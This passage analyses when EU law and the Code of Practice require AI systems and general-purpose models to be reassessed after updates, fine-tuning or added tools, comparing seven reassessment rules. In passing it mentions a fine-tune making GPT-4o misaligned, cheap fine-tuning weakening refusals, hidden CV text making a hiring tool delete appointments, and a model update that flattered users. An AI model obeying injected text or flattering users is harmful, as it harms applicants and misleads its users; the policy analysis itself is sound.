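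Other harms never enter the records. An employer doesn't learn, for example, how well the people it rejected would have worked. Version 1.0 of the hiring tool left out 48% of suitable applicants in its tests. At that rate, with 2,000 vacancies a year and eight suitable applicants for each, it would leave out about 7,700 suitable people a year. If that number doubled after an update, the employer might still be satisfied, as long as the people it hired did their jobs.

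Rejected applicants are unlikely to report discrimination either, because each sees only their own rejection, and discrimination can be detected only by comparing many decisions. Under Article 73, a breach of equality law counts as a serious incident, but a provider has to detect the breach before it can report it. Incident reporting works much better for a patient's death, which a hospital is very unlikely to overlook.

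The company can uncover some of these errors by asking recruiters to review a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's scores. If the recruiters check 5% of rejections, the company must count each mistake they find as about 20. Akhtyamov's weaker test counted such a mistake only once, which is why the agents seemed to improve as they stopped flagging cases. Weighting the mistakes this way would have removed that bias, but the lender checked only about ten unflagged cases in each batch of 500, far too few for a reliable estimate.

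Medical outcomes can arrive too late to judge one version of a system before the next is released. If a system predicts deaths within 30 days of an operation, it takes at least a month to judge its first predictions. A vendor that updates the system weekly will have released four more versions by then. Successful treatment can also make a correct alarm look false in the record, because nurses responded and the patient recovered. A system that learns from that record could become less cautious.

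The law also makes it harder to monitor systems used by police, because Article 72 does not require providers to collect sensitive operational data from police forces. The police have good reasons to keep this data secret, but as a result the providers of some of the most intrusive systems will know the least about how those systems perform.

### Approving a product or watching it

The legal and management scholars Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019) that regulators of medical AI should put less emphasis on planning for future changes, an approach the FDA had just proposed, and more on continuously monitoring for risks in use. They reasoned that if a regulator approves only frozen algorithms, the products can't learn and may become less accurate as patients and hospitals change. But if it permits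 updates, the product in use is no longer the one it approved.

They were right that freezing an algorithm does not keep it safe, as the hiring tool's trouble with two-column CVs illustrates. But the biostatisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon later showed why updates also need rules fixed in advance. They simulated policies for approving a series of modifications to a medical algorithm. Under simple policies without error-rate guarantees, accuracy regularly deteriorated over successive modifications. Policies that limited the number of bad approvals prevented this and still let most useful improvements through. However, their guarantees assumed that the patient population stayed the same, which Babic and colleagues doubted.

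Monitoring also reveals a fault only after people have been exposed to it. That may be acceptable for an alarm on a hospital ward, where nurses discover within hours whether a patient was in danger. It is much harder to justify for a hiring tool, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. How far monitoring can replace testing before release depends on how quickly the harm appears and whether someone records it.

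### Plans that cover everything

Since a planned change needs no new assessment, a provider has a reason to include as many changes as possible in its plan. In the extreme case, the software company could reserve the right to change the model, prompts, data and scoring at any time "provided that the tool remains compliant". This plan would cover every later change, and the condition would add no requirement, because the company must keep the tool compliant anyway.

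Such a plan should fail under Annex IV, which requires a detailed description and test reports. Broader plans need more tests, so companies have a reason to keep their plans narrow if an authority insists on those tests. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator agreed in 2023 that plans should be "focused and bounded". In the EU, however, an authority may not read a self-assessed product's plan until years later, after a complaint. By then, the company may have released dozens of versions under it.

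If authorities accepted only changes that a provider could describe in full detail, retraining would rarely qualify, and companies would postpone useful corrections. It is hard to allow routine updates without also letting a company permanently exempt its system from reassessment.

A plan that never stops a release may be ineffective. Akhtyamov's test rejected 98% of proposed changes, but mostly because the proposals were random, so that rate is not a benchmark for a competent engineering team. If a company has released 40 versions under its plan and rejected none, either its developers are very careful or its thresholds are very low. An authority could tell which by looking at the versions that failed, but Annex IV requires the provider to describe only the changes it made, not those it tested and abandoned.

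## When an updated or fine-tuned general-purpose model must be assessed again

Change plans and monitoring cover the hiring tool, but the language model inside it comes under separate rules. The AI company regularly releases new versions, and its customers fine-tune the model for their own products. Whether anyone has to assess the changed model again depends first on who changed it. The AI company must keep its assessment of systemic risk current while the model is in use. A customer that changes the model usually has no such duty, even if the change makes the model less safe.

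### One model from pre-training to retirement

The Act does not specify when an updated model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle includes everything that the provider, or someone acting for it, develops from the same large pre-training run, before or after release. The Commission defined the lifecycle broadly because developers compress models, merge them and train one on another's output, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

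Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, points out that further development by the original provider never creates a new model. The compute threshold for new models applies only to other companies.

Suppose an AI company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, then as many again on further training that makes it much better at breaking into networks. Legally it is still the same model, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new one. But it can't simply rely on its old assessment, because the Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

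### The one-third threshold

Under Recital 97 of the Act, a company that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model can create a new model, but the legislators did not specify when this happens. According to the European Commission, the company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of such a change, and the company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

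By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one). If the modifier trains all the parameters of the original model, both training runs involve the same number of parameters, so the threshold amounts to training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

A model with 100 billion parameters that took 10^25 operations to train would have been trained on about 17 trillion tokens. A modifier would need to train it on more than 5.6 trillion tokens to cross the threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on a million tokens, at 6 × 10^11 operations per token, takes 6 × 10^17 operations, less than one five-millionth of the threshold.

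Many modifiers don't know how much compute the original developer used, so the Commission provides fallbacks:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | a third of that amount |
| Neither, and the model has systemic risk | a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Neither, and the model has no systemic risk | a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 |

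The figure of 10^23 is the amount above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose.

The last fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model without systemic risk, a modifier that knows this figure can use almost 1.7 × 10^24 operations without becoming a provider. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the figure reaches its threshold at a fiftieth of that amount. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this lower threshold is equivalent to training on about 56 billion tokens, which a company might well use to teach the model a new language. Developers who publish their training compute help their customers by letting them use the normal rule.

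The counting rules also affect whether a modifier exceeds a threshold. Providers may use estimates that they believe to be accurate within 30%, so a modifier that reports 3 × 10^24 operations may have used up to 3.9 × 10^24, which is above the second threshold in the table. A modifier also need not count the compute used to train a stronger model whose answers it uses as training data, so it could improve a model considerably this way and stay far below the threshold.

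A powerful model could be left without a provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the second company added only 31% of the original amount, so under the one-third rule it is not a provider, and the first company did not make the modified model. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator.

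### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document its changes, including new training data, and have a copyright policy and a public summary of training content for the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission, stating how much compute it used and how it arrived at the figure, and take on all the duties in Article 55. Orrick describes modifiers' obligations as limited to the modification. That limit works for paperwork but is hard to apply to systemic risk. A tester can compare how well the original and modified models help an amateur produce a pathogen, but the danger comes from the whole modified model.

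It isn't always clear who the modifier is. If the software company fine-tunes its rented model through the AI company's online service, it supplies the data but never holds the model's parameters. The Commission wants to decide such cases individually and thinks control over the parameters may be important. The AI Office has also said, in published answers to common questions, that obligations can shift depending on how much the model is modified and on operational control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

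On that basis, there is a good argument that the AI company makes the change. The fine-tuned version would then belong to the original model's lifecycle regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used, and the AI company would have to consider it in its own risk assessment. This would be sensible, because the AI company can check the training data and test the versions it hosts. It can't do either when a customer downloads an open model and fine-tunes it privately.

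### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines explain that those who modify a model should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson, presenting the threshold, pointed out that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became its provider, thousands of small firms would have to document models that hardly differ from the original.

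The guidelines also give a safety reason for requiring the modifier to assess a model's systemic risk. The Commission believes that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change that risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Code of Practice supports this division of responsibility, because signatories must choose safeguards that are robust enough against attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and test them accordingly.

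However, training compute is a poor guide to how a modification affects safety. In the fine-tuning experiments, $0.20 of training was enough to weaken a model's refusals. If each task and its answer together took 500 tokens, the 6,000 insecure programming answers that made GPT-4o misaligned would come to 3 million tokens, whereas a modifier would need trillions to reach the threshold for a large model.

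The original provider can test in advance whether an attacker could remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of training, but not what each customer's data will do by accident, such as making a lending assistant more willing to cite religion as a reason for refusing a loan. If the product is high-risk, its provider has to check whether the fine-tuning is a substantial modification. If it is an ordinary customer service chatbot, it is possible that neither set of reassessment rules requires anyone to test it again. For models without systemic risk, even the original provider has no duty to test how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning.

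In principle, the Commission could fill part of this gap without changing the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's overview, describes significant change as the core test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb. Someone who uses a few hundred examples to strip the safeguards from a frontier model, then publishes the result, has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. But the Commission's questions and answers present the one-third figure almost as the test, so a modifier below it has good reason to think the change doesn't count as significant.

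### When the original provider must update its Model Report

The Code gives signatories more precise instructions than the guidelines do. Between full assessments, a signatory runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training or before giving more users access. It also monitors how people use the model and tracks incidents.

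Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, in the European Commission's published text, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The drafters give five examples of such grounds:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed in its report has come true | attackers find a reliable way around the filter |
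| The model's abilities, tendencies or resources have changed or will change materially | further training, new tools or more computing power while it answers |
| Its use has changed or will change materially | a customer connects it to the controls of a power grid |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred | a competitor's similar model breaks into a company's network |
| New findings suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate | better testing methods raise the score from 17 break-ins to 22 |

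Unlike the definition of a substantial modification, the list covers cases in which nobody changes the model. Under the Code, an update that only makes a model safer does not trigger this duty, because it does not undermine the justification.

Incidents with similar models count as grounds for a signatory to review its report, so the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 may have given other signatories a reason to review theirs.

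The company must repeat the full four-step assessment for every update, but it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. For example, if new tools affect only cyber risk, it may be able to keep its results on biological weapons. It must also add a changelog explaining how and why it updated the report.

The deadline for updating the report depends on the reason for the update. If the company discovers a problem, it should finish the update within a reasonable time. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the assessment and the report before it puts the changed model on the market. The AI Office normally receives the updated report within five business days of the company's internal approval. As with the first report, the company may take up to 15 business days longer under certain conditions.

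The word "materially" is the weak point, because the company decides whether a change is material and has a reason to decide that it isn't. The Code's benchmark is 20 business days per test, so a company with weekly releases cannot run a new set of full tests for each one. However, signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and explain them to the AI Office on request. An official could ask why a company considered a release too minor for an update.

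A signatory must include the model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, in its Model Report. If it later rewrites the prompt, the report is no longer accurate, but the company has to update it only if it judges that the change materially undermines its reasons for accepting the systemic risks. After the faulty update to Grok's prompt, for example, xAI could have argued that it didn't need to update a report because offensive posts are not a systemic risk.

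### The six-monthly update

Even if nothing has undermined its justification, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and resources have not changed since the last report
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
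- the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified

The regular update catches gradual change because the company must complete the full assessment even if each release since the previous assessment seemed immaterial. But it applies only to a company's most capable models, and many customers use older ones. The software company may have kept its hiring tool on an old version of the model so that its own test results stay valid. The supplier may then no longer review that version on a regular schedule, though it must still respond to incidents and other grounds for an update.

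Companies that have not signed the Code do not have to follow this timetable, but they must still assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications.

### Models and versions

The Code uses "model" in two ways, and the difference affects what a company must test. One model can have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or protected by different safeguards.

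In a risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A company therefore can't pass by testing only the version with safeguards in its public chatbot while its staff use one without filters.

When a company compares two models, "model" means a single version. If the company shows that a version without internet access is as safe as an older one, that result does not apply to a version that can browse the web.

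### The shortcut for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. This is meant to keep a developer that releases a small model alongside a large one from wasting effort on testing both equally thoroughly.

A model can serve as a reference if it has been through a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 also qualifies, even without such an assessment. In both cases, the company must know the model well enough and have no reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

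The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it passes three checks:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore small increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, resources or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

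The company must allow a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the new model passes, the company need not have outside evaluators test it before release, give them free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to send the AI Office a report and explain in it why the comparison is valid.

The shortcut is only as reliable as the reference model. Older models can serve as reference models without an assessment under the Code, a practical choice because no such assessments existed before the Code. This exception should matter less over time, because a frontier model from 2026 will rarely score as low on benchmarks as one from early 2025.

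Small increases could also add up, as with the hiring tool's monthly updates, if a company compares each new model only with its predecessor. The Code is not entirely clear on whether a model for which the company used the shortcut can become the reference for the next one.

A reference model can lose its status, for example when researchers find a dangerous ability that the original tests missed. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. During that time it can keep selling the newer model, which may have the same dangerous ability. But under the Code, a reference model is a "similar model", so the company may have to update the newer model's report much sooner if the reference model is involved in a serious incident.

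### A cheaper version and a more powerful one

Two examples, again with illustrative figures, show how these rules work. In its first assessment, the AI company's model completed 22 of 50 simulated break-ins with its safeguards off.

First, the company compresses the model, which makes it slightly weaker and cuts the price by four-fifths. The compressed model completes 19 break-ins. It counts as a version of the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. If the filter still works and nothing else has changed, the company can reasonably conclude that its justification still holds and needs no update. If the company had trained a separate small model with systemic risk, it would need a new Model Report but could try to use the shortcut.

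An attacker could still succeed more often with the cheaper version, despite its lower score, because five attempts now cost the same as one with the original model. One attempt with the original succeeds 44% of the time. If each attempt with the cheaper version had an independent 38% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 91% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a model that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task would not measure this effect. The Code lists the ease of running a model at scale as a source of risk, so the company should consider it under the third check.

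In the second example, the company leaves the parameters alone but gives the model better hacking tools and ten times as long to work. The model now completes 31 break-ins. The company has used no training compute, so a rule based on training compute would not cover the change. The Code explicitly lists new tools and more computing power as grounds for an update. The shortcut isn't available, because the score has risen and the company knows why. The company has to finish a new assessment before release, and it should also retest the filter, because the filter's earlier result came from a model with fewer tools and less time.

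The company could have avoided much of this work by testing the model with those tools and that much time at the start. Its first report would then have given a figure close to 31, and adding the tools later would have changed little. Companies therefore have an incentive under the Code to allow ample tools and time in their first tests.

If a customer adds the tools instead, it does not become a provider under the one-third rule, because it has trained nothing. The AI company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the new use materially undermines the report's justification, but it may not learn of the product until after it launches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that products that use a lot of computing power to run an unchanged model will eventually need criteria similar to those in Appendix 2. The Code does not specify how large an increase in computing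 power is material.

### Point releases in 2026

No signatory appears to have published an account of how it applied Measure 7.6 to a minor release in 2026. The Model Reports are mostly confidential, so the best available evidence is the safety documents that companies publish voluntarily.

Abraham and Bucknall describe two documents from 2026. In the document for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reports how refusal rates and other safety results changed from Gemini 3 Pro. This resembles a comparison with a reference model, but it does not show that Google used the Code's shortcut. Anthropic published more than 200 pages on Claude Opus 4.7, with comparisons to earlier Opus models, and stated that it had evaluated the final released version. For some dangerous abilities, however, it reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score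 doesn't show how the released version performs, but it is a more cautious way to estimate the worst case and fits the Code's broad use of "model".

Both companies tested releases whose version numbers changed only after the decimal point. Whether a release is legally a new model or an update depends on the pre-training run, not the version number.

There is less public evidence on smaller changes. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample document substantial new evaluations for major releases, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated model version the chatbot uses. Providers may be testing these changes carefully and telling only the AI Office.

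The guidelines seem to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 criteria, and no sign of a revised text had appeared by early December. The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary. It acknowledges that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold, but expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

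CADE reports that the AI Office plans to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies. Companies and officials may therefore work out in confidential meetings what counts as a "material" change, and a customer such as the software company might never learn which updates to its model led to a new assessment.

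## Where the line for reassessment should fall

A rule about reassessment can fail by leaving a harmful change untested or by making a company retest a harmless one. The AI Act and the Code of Practice balance these errors in their own ways, but there are other options. Regulators, researchers and companies have used or discussed seven rules for when to assess again:

- after every change
- after changes that someone judges to affect risk
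- when the computing power used for a change passes a threshold
- when test results move by a set amount
- after a fixed time
- when a change falls outside a plan agreed in advance
- never for an individual version, because authorities assess the company and its procedures instead

### Every change, or only the risky ones

One argument for reassessing a system after every change is that test results describe a single version. This rule would also avoid disputes about whether a change is large enough to matter. But hardly anyone defends a full assessment each time, because of the cost. Mills attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. At that rate, assessing 52 weekly releases would cost the software company €1.2 million to €2.1 million a year. Repeat assessments would cost less, but the company would still have a reason to save its corrections for one release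 a quarter and leave known faults in use until then.

Computers can rerun automated comparisons overnight for very little money, which a defender of the strict rule could cite in its favor. But a full assessment also includes tests in which two recruiters have to rate 4,000 applicants, so only a light check is realistic for every release.

Regulators of medicines and aircraft examine major changes more closely than minor ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes both systems. A drug company in the EU only has to notify the authorities of a slight manufacturing change, but it needs approval in advance for a change that could affect the drug's safety, quality or efficacy. Anyone who makes a major modification to a certified aircraft, such as adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental certificate that covers both the new part and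 its effect on the whole aircraft. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength.

The tests in the AI Act and the Code also depend on a judgement about risk or compliance. But nobody can calculate how 5,000 training examples will affect a language model's fairness, whereas an engineer can calculate how a winglet affects an aircraft's balance. The person making the judgement usually works for the company that would pay for the new assessment.

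Official lists of changes that always or never require reassessment, as CERRE proposes, would leave companies less room to judge changes in their own favour. The lists would work well for a new tool or a replaced model. But a small fine-tune on ordinary data could easily be listed as never requiring reassessment, even though experiments have shown that such a fine-tune can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

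### Counting computing power

According to Caputo (2025), compute thresholds have been attractive because large training runs need resources that regulators can track, and because larger runs have produced more capable models in a roughly predictable way. Governments can therefore prepare before a model exists and leave small companies alone. Caputo also sees increasing evidence that the period when compute thresholds had these advantages is ending.

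OpenAI's o1-mini shows how a threshold based on training compute can miss a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this small model, released in September 2024, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to work on an answer, which uses no training compute.

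Counting the compute is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, or count part of a run twice if the run failed and restarted. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its running time might count as training. Regulators could settle these questions, but different regulators might settle them differently, and companies could choose the accounting that keeps them below the line.

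A compute threshold works even less well for changes to an existing model, because a dangerous change can be tiny. Williams and colleagues point out that it misses fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute, and that a company can stop training just below it. They would use compute as one sign among several and suggest, as an example, starting at 10% of the compute that brings a model under regulation.

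With the Act's figure of 10^25 operations, that would be 10^24, which is less than a third of the EU's fallback threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk but still more than a million times what a small fine-tune of a large model needs. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because compute is a poor way to decide which of a developer's changes need testing, even if it is a reasonable way to decide which developers to regulate.

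### Measuring what changed

A company can also run the same tests on each new version and do a full assessment if the results have changed by more than a preset amount. Williams and colleagues consider a marked improvement in capability a good proxy for some risks, although a developer can measure it only after making the change.

Frontier developers have used triggers of this kind. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for example, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had become notably more capable or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic defined the first trigger as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better methods.

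CERRE also supports numerical thresholds where feasible, provided they don't favour one technology over another. Ferrario and Hatherley want two levels. A large shift would lead to reassessment, while a smaller one within the assessed limits would only require telling the people it affects. For the hiring tool, recruiters might get a notice when accuracy moves by one point, and the company might reassess the tool when accuracy falls by more than three.

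Random variation makes the thresholds hard to set. Suppose the company runs five independent tests on each weekly release, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a shift when nothing has changed. If the system stayed the same all year, about 23% of releases would still set off at least one alarm, or about 12 releases a year. Lowering the false alarm rate for each test to 1% would reduce that to two or three releases a year, but the tests would miss more real declines.

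Relying on measured changes also gives companies a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under regulation. Similarly, a provider that never tests for disability bias will never record a change in it. An authority could prescribe the tests and have outsiders run some of them, but there is no standard yet for testing bias in hiring. Existing tests also do little to reveal new dangers. If the hiring tool gains access to recruiters' calendars, its scores on every test in the file may stay the same.

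### Fixed dates and agreed plans

Reassessing on a fixed date requires no judgement, which is why the Act and the Code use fixed dates for certificates and six-monthly reports. It also covers cases where the product stays the same but evaluators find better methods or customers use it differently.

Reviewing on fixed dates can leave harmful changes in place too long. With a review every six months, a harmful change made at a random time stays in use for three months on average, during which the supermarket chain processes about 10,000 applications. A company could also schedule its riskiest releases for the week after a review. More frequent reviews would help, but each one costs money, so fixed dates work better as a backup to a rule triggered by events.

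Under a plan agreed in advance, such as the change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices, a type of change that nobody foresaw needs a new assessment by default. Most of the other rules would let that change go ahead unless it crossed a threshold or somebody objected. Requiring assessment by default is valuable for AI because its failures have often been surprising.

If a company's plan for future changes is broad enough to cover everything, reassessment no longer provides any protection, so someone outside the company has to approve the plan first, as the FDA does.

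### Assessing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. In their example, the law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced, general AI. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

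A developer might have to disclose at regular intervals the major capabilities and dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had tested for them. Between those dates, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. For reassessment, the main attraction of this approach is that the law would not have to define a "new" model, because the same duties would apply whether the company called something a new model, an update or a new product. Regulators could also deal with dangers that no test of a model version would reveal, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

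This removes one difficult definition but keeps another, since a "substantial" gain is about as vague as a "material" change. It also means that Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure scheme combines fixed dates with a judgement about risk, so they do not really defend the pure rule, under which nobody would examine individual versions.

They consider two objections. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and only a few firms are at the frontier. Dangerous capabilities might also spread to smaller companies that the law does not cover. They admit that they have no very good answer to the second objection.

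A more serious objection is that a company with sound procedures can still release a bad version. OpenAI had a review process in April 2025 and still released the update that made its model flatter users. Companies can also weaken their procedures. ARI, an American advocacy group, writes that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

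Supporters can reply that outsiders should write and check the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention independent auditors for high-stakes decisions as one option. A proposal in Lawfare goes further, with a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. To prevent that, the proposal relies on careful design of the organisation's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency, but nobody has yet tried this approach with AI companies.

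None of this would help with the hiring tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, and a company that sells recruitment software is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

### Five changes under seven rules

To compare the rules, suppose five changes have the following results. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the results of a change when it is made.

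| Change | What happens | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | The software company retrains the scoring step on the past 12 months of applications. Test results barely move. | no |
| Small fine-tune | It fine-tunes the rented language model on 5,000 recruiters' notes. Mentioning a disability now changes the shortlist in 6% of CV pairs instead of 1.5%. | yes |
| New underlying model | It moves to the supplier's next model. Accuracy rises by five points, and the tool passes every other test. | no |
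| New tools and an edited prompt | The hiring tool can now manage recruiters' calendars. Hidden text in a CV can make it delete appointments. | yes |
| More running time | The AI company lets its model work ten times as long on a task. The model completes 31 of 50 simulated break-ins instead of 22. | yes |

The next table shows whether each rule would lead to a new assessment. It assumes a plan that covers only the routine retraining.

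| Rule | Retraining (harmless) | Fine-tune (harmful) | New model (harmless) | New tools (harmful) | More time (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judged risk | no | probably not | yes | yes | probably |
| Compute threshold | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Measured shift | no | if the tests cover disability | if improvements count | not with the old tests | if testers use the extra time |
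| Fixed time | at the next date | at the next date | at the next date | at the next date | at the next date |
| Agreed plan | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Company only | no | no | no | no | no |

The compute threshold does worst among the rules that require examining any versions. It misses all three harmful changes and applies only to a harmless one. The example slightly understates the threshold's value, because the new model might have been dangerous, and a regulator tracking compute could have known about it before anyone trained it.

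Reassessing the new model looks unnecessary only in hindsight. The company could not have known that the tool would pass until it had run the tests, so a rule that requires them serves its purpose. Retraining is different because the company has rehearsed the same procedure before.

The agreed plan does best only because it is narrow. If the company had reserved the right to "improve the tool as needed", the plan's row would look like the last row in the table. Judgement and measurement complement each other. An engineer who knows how attackers work would probably see the danger of giving the tool calendar access, while the disability test would reveal the damage from the fine-tune.

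### Cost, predictability, checking and gaming

The table compares the rules on four practical criteria, close to the ones that Williams and colleagues use for their own list of triggers.

| Rule | Cost | Can the company predict the answer? | Can an outsider check it? | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | very high | yes | yes, from release records | assess each version superficially |
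| Judged risk | moderate | often not | with difficulty | call the change minor |
| Compute threshold | low | yes | yes, with access to training records | stop just below it, or add running time instead |
| Measured shift | moderate | only after testing | yes, by rerunning the tests | choose tests that rarely move |
| Fixed time | moderate and steady | yes | very easily | make risky changes just after a review |
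| Agreed plan | high at first, then low | yes, if the plan is precise | yes, if someone reads the plan | write a broad plan |
| Company only | moderate, however many releases there are | yes | the paperwork easily, the practice less so | keep good procedures on paper |

An official can quickly check a date or a compute figure, but neither is closely related to whether a particular change is dangerous. Judging the risk requires engineers, access to the system and time, which authorities lack. A regulator with few staff might therefore choose a rule it can enforce over one that would be more accurate in theory. The agreed plan partly solves this problem, because an official has to make the difficult judgement only once for a whole series of releases.

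### California's law on frontier models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. Instead, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in a published framework how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

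The company decides where the line falls, but it must publish that decision in its framework. It must comply with the framework, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it does. It can move the line later, but it must justify any material change to the framework and publish it within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so the public may never learn where they draw the line.

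SB 53 also uses several of the other rules. A model is covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk. Developers must count the original training and later modifications together, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Large developers must review their framework every year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This last duty applies to unreleased models, on which the EU's position is disputed.

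Little is known about the results. The duties are in force, and California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year, according to the National Law Review. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, but other large developers were likely to cross it soon.

The transparency reports need only summarize the risk assessments, so it will be difficult to tell from them whether companies apply their own definitions honestly. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Developers seem comfortable with this approach. Anthropic has proposed a similar federal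 rule, under which companies would update their published safety documents when they substantially modify a model.

### Software updates for cars

Cars can also change after an official assessment. In most countries that follow the United Nations' vehicle rules, an authority tests and approves a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers what happens when the manufacturer later changes the software. It entered into force on 22 January 2021.

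The regulation has two parts. First, an authority examines the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years (Intecs Solutions, 2021). Second, the manufacturer must check whether each update affects the car's approval. This includes updates installed by cable in a workshop, according to the software company itemis. If an update does affect the approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval, according to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. New braking software might need one of these, though a new radio menu presumably would not.

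Manufacturers also use an identifier called an RXSWIN for the software relevant to a car's approval, and they must be able to show at any time which software versions it stands for. The hiring tool could have a similar code for the assessed combination of language model, prompts and filters, so that a customer or an authority could tell whether the tool in use was the one in the technical file.

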